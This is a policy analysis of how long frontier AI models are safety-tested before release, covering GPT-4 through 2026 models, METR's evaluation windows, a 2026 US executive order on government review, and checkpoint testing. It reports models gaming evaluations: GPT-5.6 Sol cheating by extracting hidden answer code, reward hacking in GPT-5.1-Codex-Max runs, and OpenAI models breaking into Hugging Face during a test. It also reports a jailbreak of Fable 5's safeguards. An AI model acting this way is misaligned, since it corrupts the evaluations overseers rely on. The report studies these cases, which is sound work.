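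Embedding outside evaluators at a developer could save some of the time and money spent on testing, because evaluators who already have accounts, security clearance and staff contacts don't need to repeat that setup for each model. They could also start earlier. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after many of its employees were already using the model, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

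The salaries would be small for a frontier developer. Five full-time evaluators would cost $1.25 million to $2.25 million a year at METR's advertised rates, plus computing and the time of the staff who work with them. But each additional developer would need its own team, and evaluators with the right skills are scarce enough that the big companies could hire them away from the institutes.

Embedded evaluators may find something that the developer would rather not hear. Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may also come to see problems as the staff do. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, as would a public notice whenever a company ends an arrangement or blocks a report.

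The draft of the larger American bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further, according to Transformer. It would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor and put the federal centre in charge of the licences. A developer could replace an auditor it disliked but couldn't do without one. It could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

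## How long testing has taken, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The time safety testing takes can be measured as a testing window, which runs from a tester's first access to a model until the results are due, or as added delay, which is how much testing postpones the launch. Press reports often compare the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 with the mere days it spent on its models two years later, but the two figures measure different things. A developer can test for six months without adding any delay if it needs those months to finish the product anyway. A test that takes an afternoon can still delay the launch by weeks if the result shows that the model needs fixing.

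### GPT-4: seven months between training and launch

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and the company then evaluated, adversarially tested and improved the model for about seven months, until its launch on 14 March 2023. OpenAI has also given two other figures: six months spent making the model "safer and more aligned", on its product page, and eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

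"Training" here most likely means pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. A pretrained model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. Ryan Lowe, who helped build GPT-4 and co-led the team responsible for making models behave as people intend, told Kahn (2023) that OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use (*With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

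Critics soon asked whether OpenAI had held back a finished product or had only counted the months needed to make any raw model usable. Some evidence suggests a real delay. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports that the raw model did as well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, as the version after post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product), which means that much of GPT-4's ability already existed in August 2022. One participant in the debate pointed out that OpenAI had a usable version some months before launch, though it was worse than the final one in most respects. A less cautious company might have sold that version. OpenAI also said that it took eight months partly because it worried about starting a race between developers. But forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would slow such a race further, and OpenAI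 launched without explaining why it didn't wait.

The argument that testing did not delay GPT-4 for long rests on what OpenAI did in those months. Lowe told Kahn that some of the feedback used to refine GPT-4 came from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. That part of the work couldn't have started until about three months after pretraining ended. OpenAI also trained the model on examples of accurate answers so that it would invent fewer facts, which customers want as much as safety researchers do. In its launch-day description of the six months, quoted by the programmer Willison, OpenAI credited lessons from both ChatGPT and its own adversarial testing.

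If product work and safety work run side by side, the added delay is:

*added delay = max(P, S) − P*

where *P* is the time the product work needs and *S* the time the safety work needs, both counted from the end of pretraining. If the product needs five months and the safety work seven, safety adds two months. If both need seven, it adds nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *P* for GPT-4, and even OpenAI might struggle to separate the two, because the same rounds of training served both purposes. Six months is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the delay that safety work caused. The true figure was probably much lower.

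Despite GPT-4's long testing period, testers also didn't have months with the final model. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of the launched version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had already tested several similar versions.

### GPT-4o: one week for the final tests

Outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI. They worked for about ten weeks before the model launched on 13 May and about six weeks after. Some of the later work probably covered features that weren't public yet, because OpenAI initially held back some of the model's multimedia abilities to continue its safety work.

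OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks took much less time. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covers risks such as help with biological weapons. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

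A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed the one-week window and said it was long enough to complete them but "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future. Both sides accept the one-week figure, so it is better established than most claims from unnamed sources, but they disagree about whether a week was enough.

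The team kept testing to a week partly by doing some of the work beforehand. It began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It also booked human evaluators in several cities to be on standby for the model's arrival. The process cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the same team member. This is one of the few public cost figures from inside a developer, but it is an unnamed employee's estimate, and it is unclear whether it includes the rehearsals. It could well exceed the $50,000 to $200,000 calculated earlier for GPT-4's outside experts over several months.

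The company also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up something alarming. This would have kept the launch date but meant releasing a weaker product, and it gave the testers a realistic way to oppose releasing the newer version. But the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the findings and advises the company's leaders, that the week would leave it little time to analyse the results.

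### o3 and the report of April 2025

The comparison between months and days comes mainly from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week. One of them called the change "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported.

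OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by training a model further on specialised data, for example about biology, to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints instead of the version the public would get.

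OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that there was no agreed standard for tests with extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

OpenAI's o3 system card says that METR's work "spanned 15 days" and covered earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Outside assessors also received the release candidates, the versions OpenAI intended to launch, and the American and British government institutes had early access. METR's 15 days don't contradict the eight people, because testers can get different amounts of time, but they do show that "days" was not true for every tester.

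The contrast with GPT-4 is also smaller when measured in working hours. The GPT-4 experts whom Murgia interviewed each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model, which would fit into a five-day week, but they had several months to do it. They could return to the model after OpenAI had changed it, check whether a repair worked and try new ideas. According to Windows Central, the Financial Times also reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. If that is right, a tester who works 40 hours in one week is likely to find less than one who spreads them over two months.

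### The windows side by side

METR's tests are the closest thing to a consistent series, because they covered similar abilities in several of OpenAI's models. METR apparently had about ten days for o1-preview in September 2024. In February 2025, it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. It then had 15 days for o3, and it had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. The launch dates below for the models METR tested in 2025 match those in its *Evaluation reports*.

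| Model and launch | Stated window | What it covers | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Six months; training ended in August 2022 | All of OpenAI's safety work, including more training | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Early March to late June 2024 | Outside red-teaming of successive versions | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Unnamed sources and an unnamed OpenAI employee, in the Sun Journal reprint |
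| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | One week | METR's first access to release | METR |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 15 days | METR's work on checkpoints | OpenAI |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Days, for some less than a week | Staff and outside groups | Eight unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Over three weeks, at most five | Longest continuous outside access | Future of Life Institute |
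| Grok-4, July 2025 | Over five weeks | Longest continuous outside access | xAI, in a survey answer |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's first access to release | METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Over two weeks, at most three | Longest continuous outside access | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Less than a week | Access for AISI and Apollo Research | Charnock and colleagues |
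| Unnamed models, 2026 | Days instead of weeks | Access for some outside testers | Unnamed testers, in Axios |

Only GPT-4's row gives the date training ended. For the other models, outsiders can see how long testers had but not how much time passed between the end of training and release. Most of the rows also concern OpenAI, so they can't show whether testing times at its rivals followed the same trend.

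The two entries for GPT-5 differ because they define testing time differently. METR counted from its first access to the release, while the Future of Life Institute recorded the longest unbroken period of access that any outside tester had. A gap in access between versions could explain the difference, since OpenAI gave its testers early checkpoints and variants with fewer safeguards. By METR's count, the testing period matched the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

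METR's testing windows grew from about one week in February 2025 to about four in August, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline since GPT-4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* seemed to confirm the decline, reporting METR's remark that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. The article later carried a clarification that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, according to the version in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

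The testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 may have seen a reversal since then. Their complaint matches what Charnock and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the testers named no models and gave no exact numbers. METR (2026) didn't state how long it had GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated that June. Testers also have an interest in asking for more time, as developers have in saying that there was enough. There is good evidence that some outside testers have had a week or less with important models, but much weaker evidence on whether the typical window has shrunk since 2024.

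### How much automation explains

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tests that a program can both run and grade, because using more machines makes them faster. In the o3 system card, for instance, OpenAI describes an automated grader that checks whether the model's answers to harmful requests break the company's policies.

Testing that also needs people speeds up much less:

*testing time = H + M ÷ s*

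*H* is the time people take, *M* is the time the machines take at their original speed, and *s* is how many times faster the machines become. METR's usual procedure, described earlier, takes at least one to two weeks per model, but its roughly 1,000 agent runs should take only about a day. Even if the runs were instant, a one-week evaluation would still take six days and a two-week evaluation would take 13.

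Automation can also reduce some of the human work. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs that OpenAI launched in November 2025, it used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for reward hacking. METR said people then re-scored the clear cases. Checking every run by hand would have taken far longer.

Long tasks set a minimum testing time that extra machines can't reduce, because an agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a single program in the MirrorCode test. If testers have to run such a task five times, fixing faults between runs, they need at least 70 hours, or about three days, not counting repair time. This minimum rises as models take on longer tasks.

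A second legitimate reason for a shorter window is that testers can build on earlier results. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a small step beyond GPT-5, so it could rely on much of its GPT-5 assessment. It also extended the trend six months and estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a 50% time horizon of at most about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered that too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Such a forecast can reduce the work needed on the next model considerably, although METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend.

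The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder. The other two reasons could also be true, since a company can automate its tests and use all the time it saves to launch earlier instead of testing more. OpenAI's reply, as The Decoder reported it, included no figures for the time saved, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change is due to automation.

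### What testers had to leave out

The most useful evidence on short testing windows comes from evaluators' own lists of what they didn't finish. METR measured no more ability in o1-preview than in the best public models it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Someone who fixes them after launch may get much more out of the model than the testers did.

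METR had the same problem with o3. TechCrunch reported that METR used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation (work to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts and tools) to produce higher scores. With GPT-4.5, METR ran only preliminary tests on an earlier checkpoint, and the model scored between GPT-4o and o1. That score made a serious mistake less likely, because both older models were already public.

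METR could not complete a fully fair comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It thought a better comparison was unlikely to change its conclusions, because the runs it completed suggested that OpenAI's scaffold performed worse on these tasks. METR had time to inspect many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint, and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving these out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The 28% increase is small compared with the 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but a team with only a few days might not have found the problematic tasks.

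If the Financial Times was right, the missing misuse tests at OpenAI are a more serious gap. The Decoder noted that in its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI described how GPT-4o could solve one biological task after extra training but gave no such result for newer models. Preparing the data, training the model and having experts judge the answers all take time. Still, no public evidence shows that OpenAI skipped these tests because of a deadline, and it may have decided that they weren't worth the money.

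A longer window would not have helped with several other omissions. METR's assessment of GPT-5 left out misuse, weapons knowledge and the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because METR had chosen to study other risks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities. Even with more time, an evaluator would need access to the developer's records to check such a claim.

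GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a model's behaviour can spoil a measurement. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
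|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. With more time, METR could have closed loopholes in the tasks and repeated the runs. It also says that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether future models will misbehave less or just hide it better, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

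### A launch that did move

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of added delay than GPT-4. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release while it strengthened its security systems and practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The announcement came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The delay may have been longer or shorter, depending on when the company had originally planned to launch.

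OpenAI attributed those weeks to security work, so they don't count as testing time either. Giving evaluators fewer days with the model would probably not have brought the launch forward by much, but better containment of the earlier tests might have.

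## Government review before release: the United States in 2026

The government can also delay a release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can show their most capable models to federal agencies for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later his administration forced a model off the market, and before the end of the month it asked OpenAI to hold back another.

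### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns the security of the government's own computers. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of the models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers.

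The classified test determines which models the scheme covers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking.

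Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not name the agency that tests a model during the 30 days. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has only an advisory role, through its parent body, NIST. It also tests models under separate voluntary agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, five developers had such agreements by May 2026, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Those tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so one model could go through two federal reviews with different aims.

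In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The public launch usually follows the partner phase, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, so the delay before public launch can be longer than 30 days. The order sets no limit on the partner phase.

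Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from reading the section as authority to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, likewise concludes that public release does not depend on government approval. But the clause restricts only the use of section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls.

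The order mentions no fee for developers and no extra money for the agencies, but developers still have to pay for their own part of the work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise them to have staff with security clearances, rules for protecting trade secrets and a release schedule that allows for the 30 days.

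### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to unnamed sources in a report carried by KRDO, a Colorado news outlet. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* also mentions the push for 14 days, citing The Information and other media.

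The full text of the draft, in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, describes a "voluntary framework" and has the same licensing clause, word for word, as the signed order. Press reports disagreed about whether the draft was mandatory, and Quartz (2026) wrongly wrote that it would have required companies to give officials access before release. The mistake may come from reports in early May that the administration was considering a mandatory review.

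*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes in the signed order: the shorter window and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce. Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June because he felt enough of the industry supported 30 days, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

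Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. Fourteen days is ten working days, close to what METR had for o3, and would leave little time to repair faulty tasks or repeat long runs.

A longer window also means that the government has more models to test at once. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had been covered and every review had used the whole window, the average number under review at any time would have been:

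- with 90 days: 6 × 90 ÷ 90 = 6 models
- with 30 days: 6 × 30 ÷ 90 = 2 models
- with 14 days: 6 × 14 ÷ 90 = about 1 model

For an agency with a small staff, the cut from 90 days to 30 may therefore reduce the attention each model gets by less than it seems to.

### Alongside the company's own tests, or after them

The order doesn't require a developer to finish its own tests before the government starts. How much a review delays the launch depends mainly on how far the two overlap:

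*added delay = max(0, d + G − C)*

*C* is the number of days the company still needs for its own testing and repairs, *G* is the length of the government's review, and *d* is the number of days between the start of the company's work and the government's first access. Suppose the company needs three weeks and the government uses all 30 days:

| When the government gets the model | Calculation | Added delay |
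|---|---|---|
| On the first day of the company's tests | 0 + 30 − 21 | 9 days |
| A week into them | 7 + 30 − 21 | 16 days |
| After they end | 21 + 30 − 21 | 30 days |

If the company needed six weeks, a review that started within the first 12 days would add nothing.

Early access works better for testing a model's abilities than for testing its safeguards, which developers may still be changing shortly before launch. For example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in the month before it launched. If officials test the final safeguards, they have to do part of their review near the end of the company's own work.

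The partner phase adds to the delay if the company would otherwise have gone straight to a public launch. A full 30-day review followed by two weeks with trusted partners would then delay the launch by 44 days.

### Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. A 30-day window starting with the order could not have ended before 2 July, and the agencies had not yet designed the scheme. However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

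On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The two products share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both products for everyone.

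The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's reasons because the government has not disclosed the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

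Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

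Fable 5 was therefore offline for 19 of its first 22 days. All 19 days came after launch, so they were neither a testing window nor a delay to the release. The interruption was probably more disruptive than an equally long delay before launch, because customers had already started building on the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on the model's expected return, describes automated work that stopped halfway through and companies that hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models.

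After the withdrawal, Anthropic offered the government more than the order asks for. It promised earlier access to both models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It did not state the amount. These contributions to the cost of public testing are voluntary, but Anthropic offered them at the end of a dispute in which the government could keep the company's best product off the market.

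### GPT-5.6: a limited release first

Before the public launch of GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and had shown officials its plans and what the models could do.

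The limited preview began on 26 June. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case and that the criteria were unclear. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview and expected a general release "in the coming weeks". On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had set the public launch for 9 July.

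The public launch came 13 days after the preview. The request added all 13 days if OpenAI was otherwise ready to launch publicly on 26 June, and fewer if the company still had work to finish. It almost certainly caused some delay, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the full release would be late, and the company said a staggered launch was not its preferred approach.

Those 13 days came before the June order's scheme existed, but they were closer to its partner phase than to its 30 days of government access.

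It is unclear how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official also denied giving OpenAI approval or a "green light" and told Axios that companies don't need permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the end of the restrictions). No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had been offline for exactly two weeks when the GPT-5.6 preview began. Another official had said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, which a person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime" (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

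### GPT-6 Astra: a review during security work

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before its release in September. The administration had finished designing the scheme by then. CBS News reported this in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* on 3 August, the first Monday after the order's 60-day deadline.

A 30-day review that began on 3 August would have ended on 2 September, the day before OpenAI started to roll out Astra. The match may be a coincidence, since the review could have started earlier or later. A full review starting on 7 August, when OpenAI announced it was postponing the model, would have run until 6 September, three days into the rollout.

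The review accounts for some of the 27 days between that announcement and the rollout only if Astra still had to wait for the agencies after OpenAI finished its security work.

| Model | What the government did | Dates in 2026 | Added delay before public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Forced a withdrawal after release | 12 June to 1 July | None, but 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release first | 26 June to 9 July | Up to 13 days |
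| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model before release | Before 3 September | Between 0 and 27 days after the announced postponement, shared with security work |

The delays are calculated from the dates. Only Astra's case resembles the review the order describes, and its delay is the hardest to measure.

### American agencies first, then Britain's

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government and AISI tested its safeguards in the same few weeks. A request reported in September 2026 would instead have US agencies test new models before AISI does.

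This problem had already come up in May, when an industry source told Axios that it was unclear whether companies could share a model with allied countries during the proposed 90 days (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). The signed order describes government access to a model before its release to "other trusted partners", but doesn't specify whether an allied government's testing institute counts as one. If such institutes do count, AISI would have to wait until the American window closed.

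Suppose the US review takes 30 days and AISI needs three weeks. Testing takes 30 days if the two reviews run at the same time and 51 if they run one after the other, so a developer that gives each institute its full time in sequence would launch three weeks later. A developer that refuses to move its launch date would have to shorten one of the reviews, most likely AISI's, because it comes second. That would be a poor trade for the public, because more of AISI's findings than CAISI's have appeared in system cards.

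Testing in sequence adds less time than this when computing is the bottleneck. In the earlier example of a connection limited to one million tokens a minute, AISI's hacking suite took about 12 days for one tester. If two testers with suites of that size share the connection, both finish after about 25 days. If they take turns, the first finishes after about 12 days and the second after about 25, so the total doesn't change. Testing in sequence does take longer when the slow part is human work, such as red-teaming or analysing results, because two teams could do that work at the same time.

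AISI could also skip part of its preparation if the American agencies gave it their list of broken tasks and successful attacks. Classified results would be harder to share.

### Does a review put American companies behind?

Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for not signing the May draft. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that review could slow American companies and that a voluntary system could become mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft, but they accept in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a 90-day delay is a real disadvantage in a fast race, because a company that takes part launches later than one that doesn't.

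Customers rushed to replace Fable 5, partly with Chinese models, which shows that they can switch quickly. This is weaker evidence of what they would do during a review before launch, because they can keep using the developer's previous model while the review takes place.

A fixed delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. If a developer releases a model every four months and each launches 30 days late, they still arrive four months apart, and a rival gains 30 days once. The loss accumulates only if a late launch slows work on the next model, for instance because the developer has less revenue to spend on computing or the review occupies the engineers who would build that model. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that an opponent could sincerely believe in such a compounding loss, but they don't estimate it.

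They argue that the security benefits justify even a 90-day review. That case is easier to make for the signed order, which limits the review to 30 days, lets developers run their own tests meanwhile, and is voluntary. But the limit applies only to government access. If an open-ended partner phase follows, the total delay has no limit, and the GPT-5.6 preview began without a public end date.

A week before the order was signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that without a settled process the government would intervene through back channels and improvise under pressure. The Fable 5 case came close to what they described. It is good evidence that a developer can lose weeks when the rules are unclear. It does little to show that a longer test would have prevented the problem, because the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards and still intervened when someone else found a gap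 in them.

There was no agreed standard for how serious a gap in a model's safeguards had to be to justify intervention. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases, because no developer can prevent every one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale could shorten disputes after launch, but the companies writing it have an interest in a high threshold for intervention. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the withdrawal by taking the finding seriously and fixing the problem or pausing access.

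Others think the order does too little. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, said that companies can still release powerful models without meaningful review and criticised the lack of guidance on what happens when a test finds a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Without such guidance, a review that finds weaknesses can hold up a launch for longer than the tests took.

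### Secret rules

Administration officials announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose its text, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the framework covers hacking ability, as the order requires. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

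The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test. Neither reason applies to the procedure, so the government could publish who runs the review, when the 30 days start, how long the partner phase can last and how a company can challenge a decision.

Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that a classified threshold and a say in choosing partners let officials favor some companies over others. Companies outside the chosen group could be slower to prepare for new cyber threats. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, on an instruction that reportedly came within days of the order. The public therefore has less information for checking officials' decisions.

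Secrecy can add to the delay. A developer that doesn't know the threshold has to either ask the NSA about each strong model or set aside 30 days that it may not need. Participating developers may have seen the framework, but their customers have not and can't tell whether a new model will arrive in a week or in two months.

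## Testing checkpoints during training to shorten the wait before launch

Training a frontier model takes months, and the developer saves checkpoints along the way. If the developer tests some of them while training continues, it can finish most of the slow testing before the release candidate exists. It then only has to confirm that the release candidate performs as the earlier results predicted.

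### How the method works

The developer first picks a few checkpoints at which the model has probably become much more capable since the last test. Good choices are the point where the new model overtakes the previous one, the end of pretraining, and the end of each long round of post-training. Testers learn little from a checkpoint that is weaker than models already on sale.

A raw checkpoint continues text instead of following instructions, which is why the experts who tested GPT-4 struggled with one. The developer therefore gives each chosen checkpoint brief post-training, enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, with little or no training to refuse. Testers also need good prompts and tools. Google's Project Naptime used basic elicitation techniques to raise performance on one class of hacking tests from 5% to 100%. If a developer does too little post-training or elicitation,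 its early results will be too low, and so will any forecast it bases on them.

The slowest tests come next, such as long agent runs, trials with human participants and probing by weapons experts. An easier and cheaper test may be enough while the model is still far from a dangerous level. The developer has to be confident that a model would pass the easier test well before it became dangerous, and it needs to have the full test ready for when a model does pass.

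The developer then forecasts how the release candidate will score. Suppose three checkpoints, each with twice the training of the one before, solve 12%, 20% and 28% of a set of hacking tasks. If the release candidate is one more doubling away, continuing the rise of 8 percentage points per doubling gives a forecast of 36%. Writing down the forecast and its likely range before testing the release candidate makes a surprising result harder to explain away.

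Finally, testers try the release candidate on a short set of tasks. The set should include tasks that the checkpoints barely solved or narrowly failed, and some that every checkpoint failed. A short set can detect only large changes. With 30 tasks, one attempt at each and an expected success rate of 36%, chance alone can move the result by about 17 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 30)). Testers would notice a jump to 60% but could easily miss a rise to 45%.

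### Eight weeks of testing, one or two weeks of delay

This invented timeline contains eight weeks of tests, seven of them before the release candidate is ready:

| When | What the testers do | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before the release candidate | Prepare while the developer post-trains the first checkpoint | None |
| 7 to 5 weeks before | Run long agent tasks on the first checkpoint and check the records for faults and cheating | 3 weeks |
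| 4 and 3 weeks before | Have weapons experts probe a later checkpoint and run a planning trial | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks before and the last week | Attack a draft of the safeguards | 2 weeks |
| First week after | Repeat the short set and attack the final safeguards | 1 week |
| Second week after | Investigate any result outside the forecast range | Only if needed |

If the product is otherwise ready to launch, testing adds one week, or two if there is a surprise. More generally:

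*added delay = F + max(0, E − L)*

*E* is the time the early tests take, here seven weeks, and *F* is the time the final tests take, here one week. *L* is the time between the first testable checkpoint and the release candidate. If *L* is only three weeks, the delay is 1 + (7 − 3) = 5 weeks. If the release candidate is so different that the team has to repeat everything, the delay goes back up to eight weeks and the early tests have saved no time.

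Testing checkpoints during training adds to the total amount of testing, because testers run part of the suite twice. The developer also has to post-train checkpoints that it will never sell.

### How far apart to test

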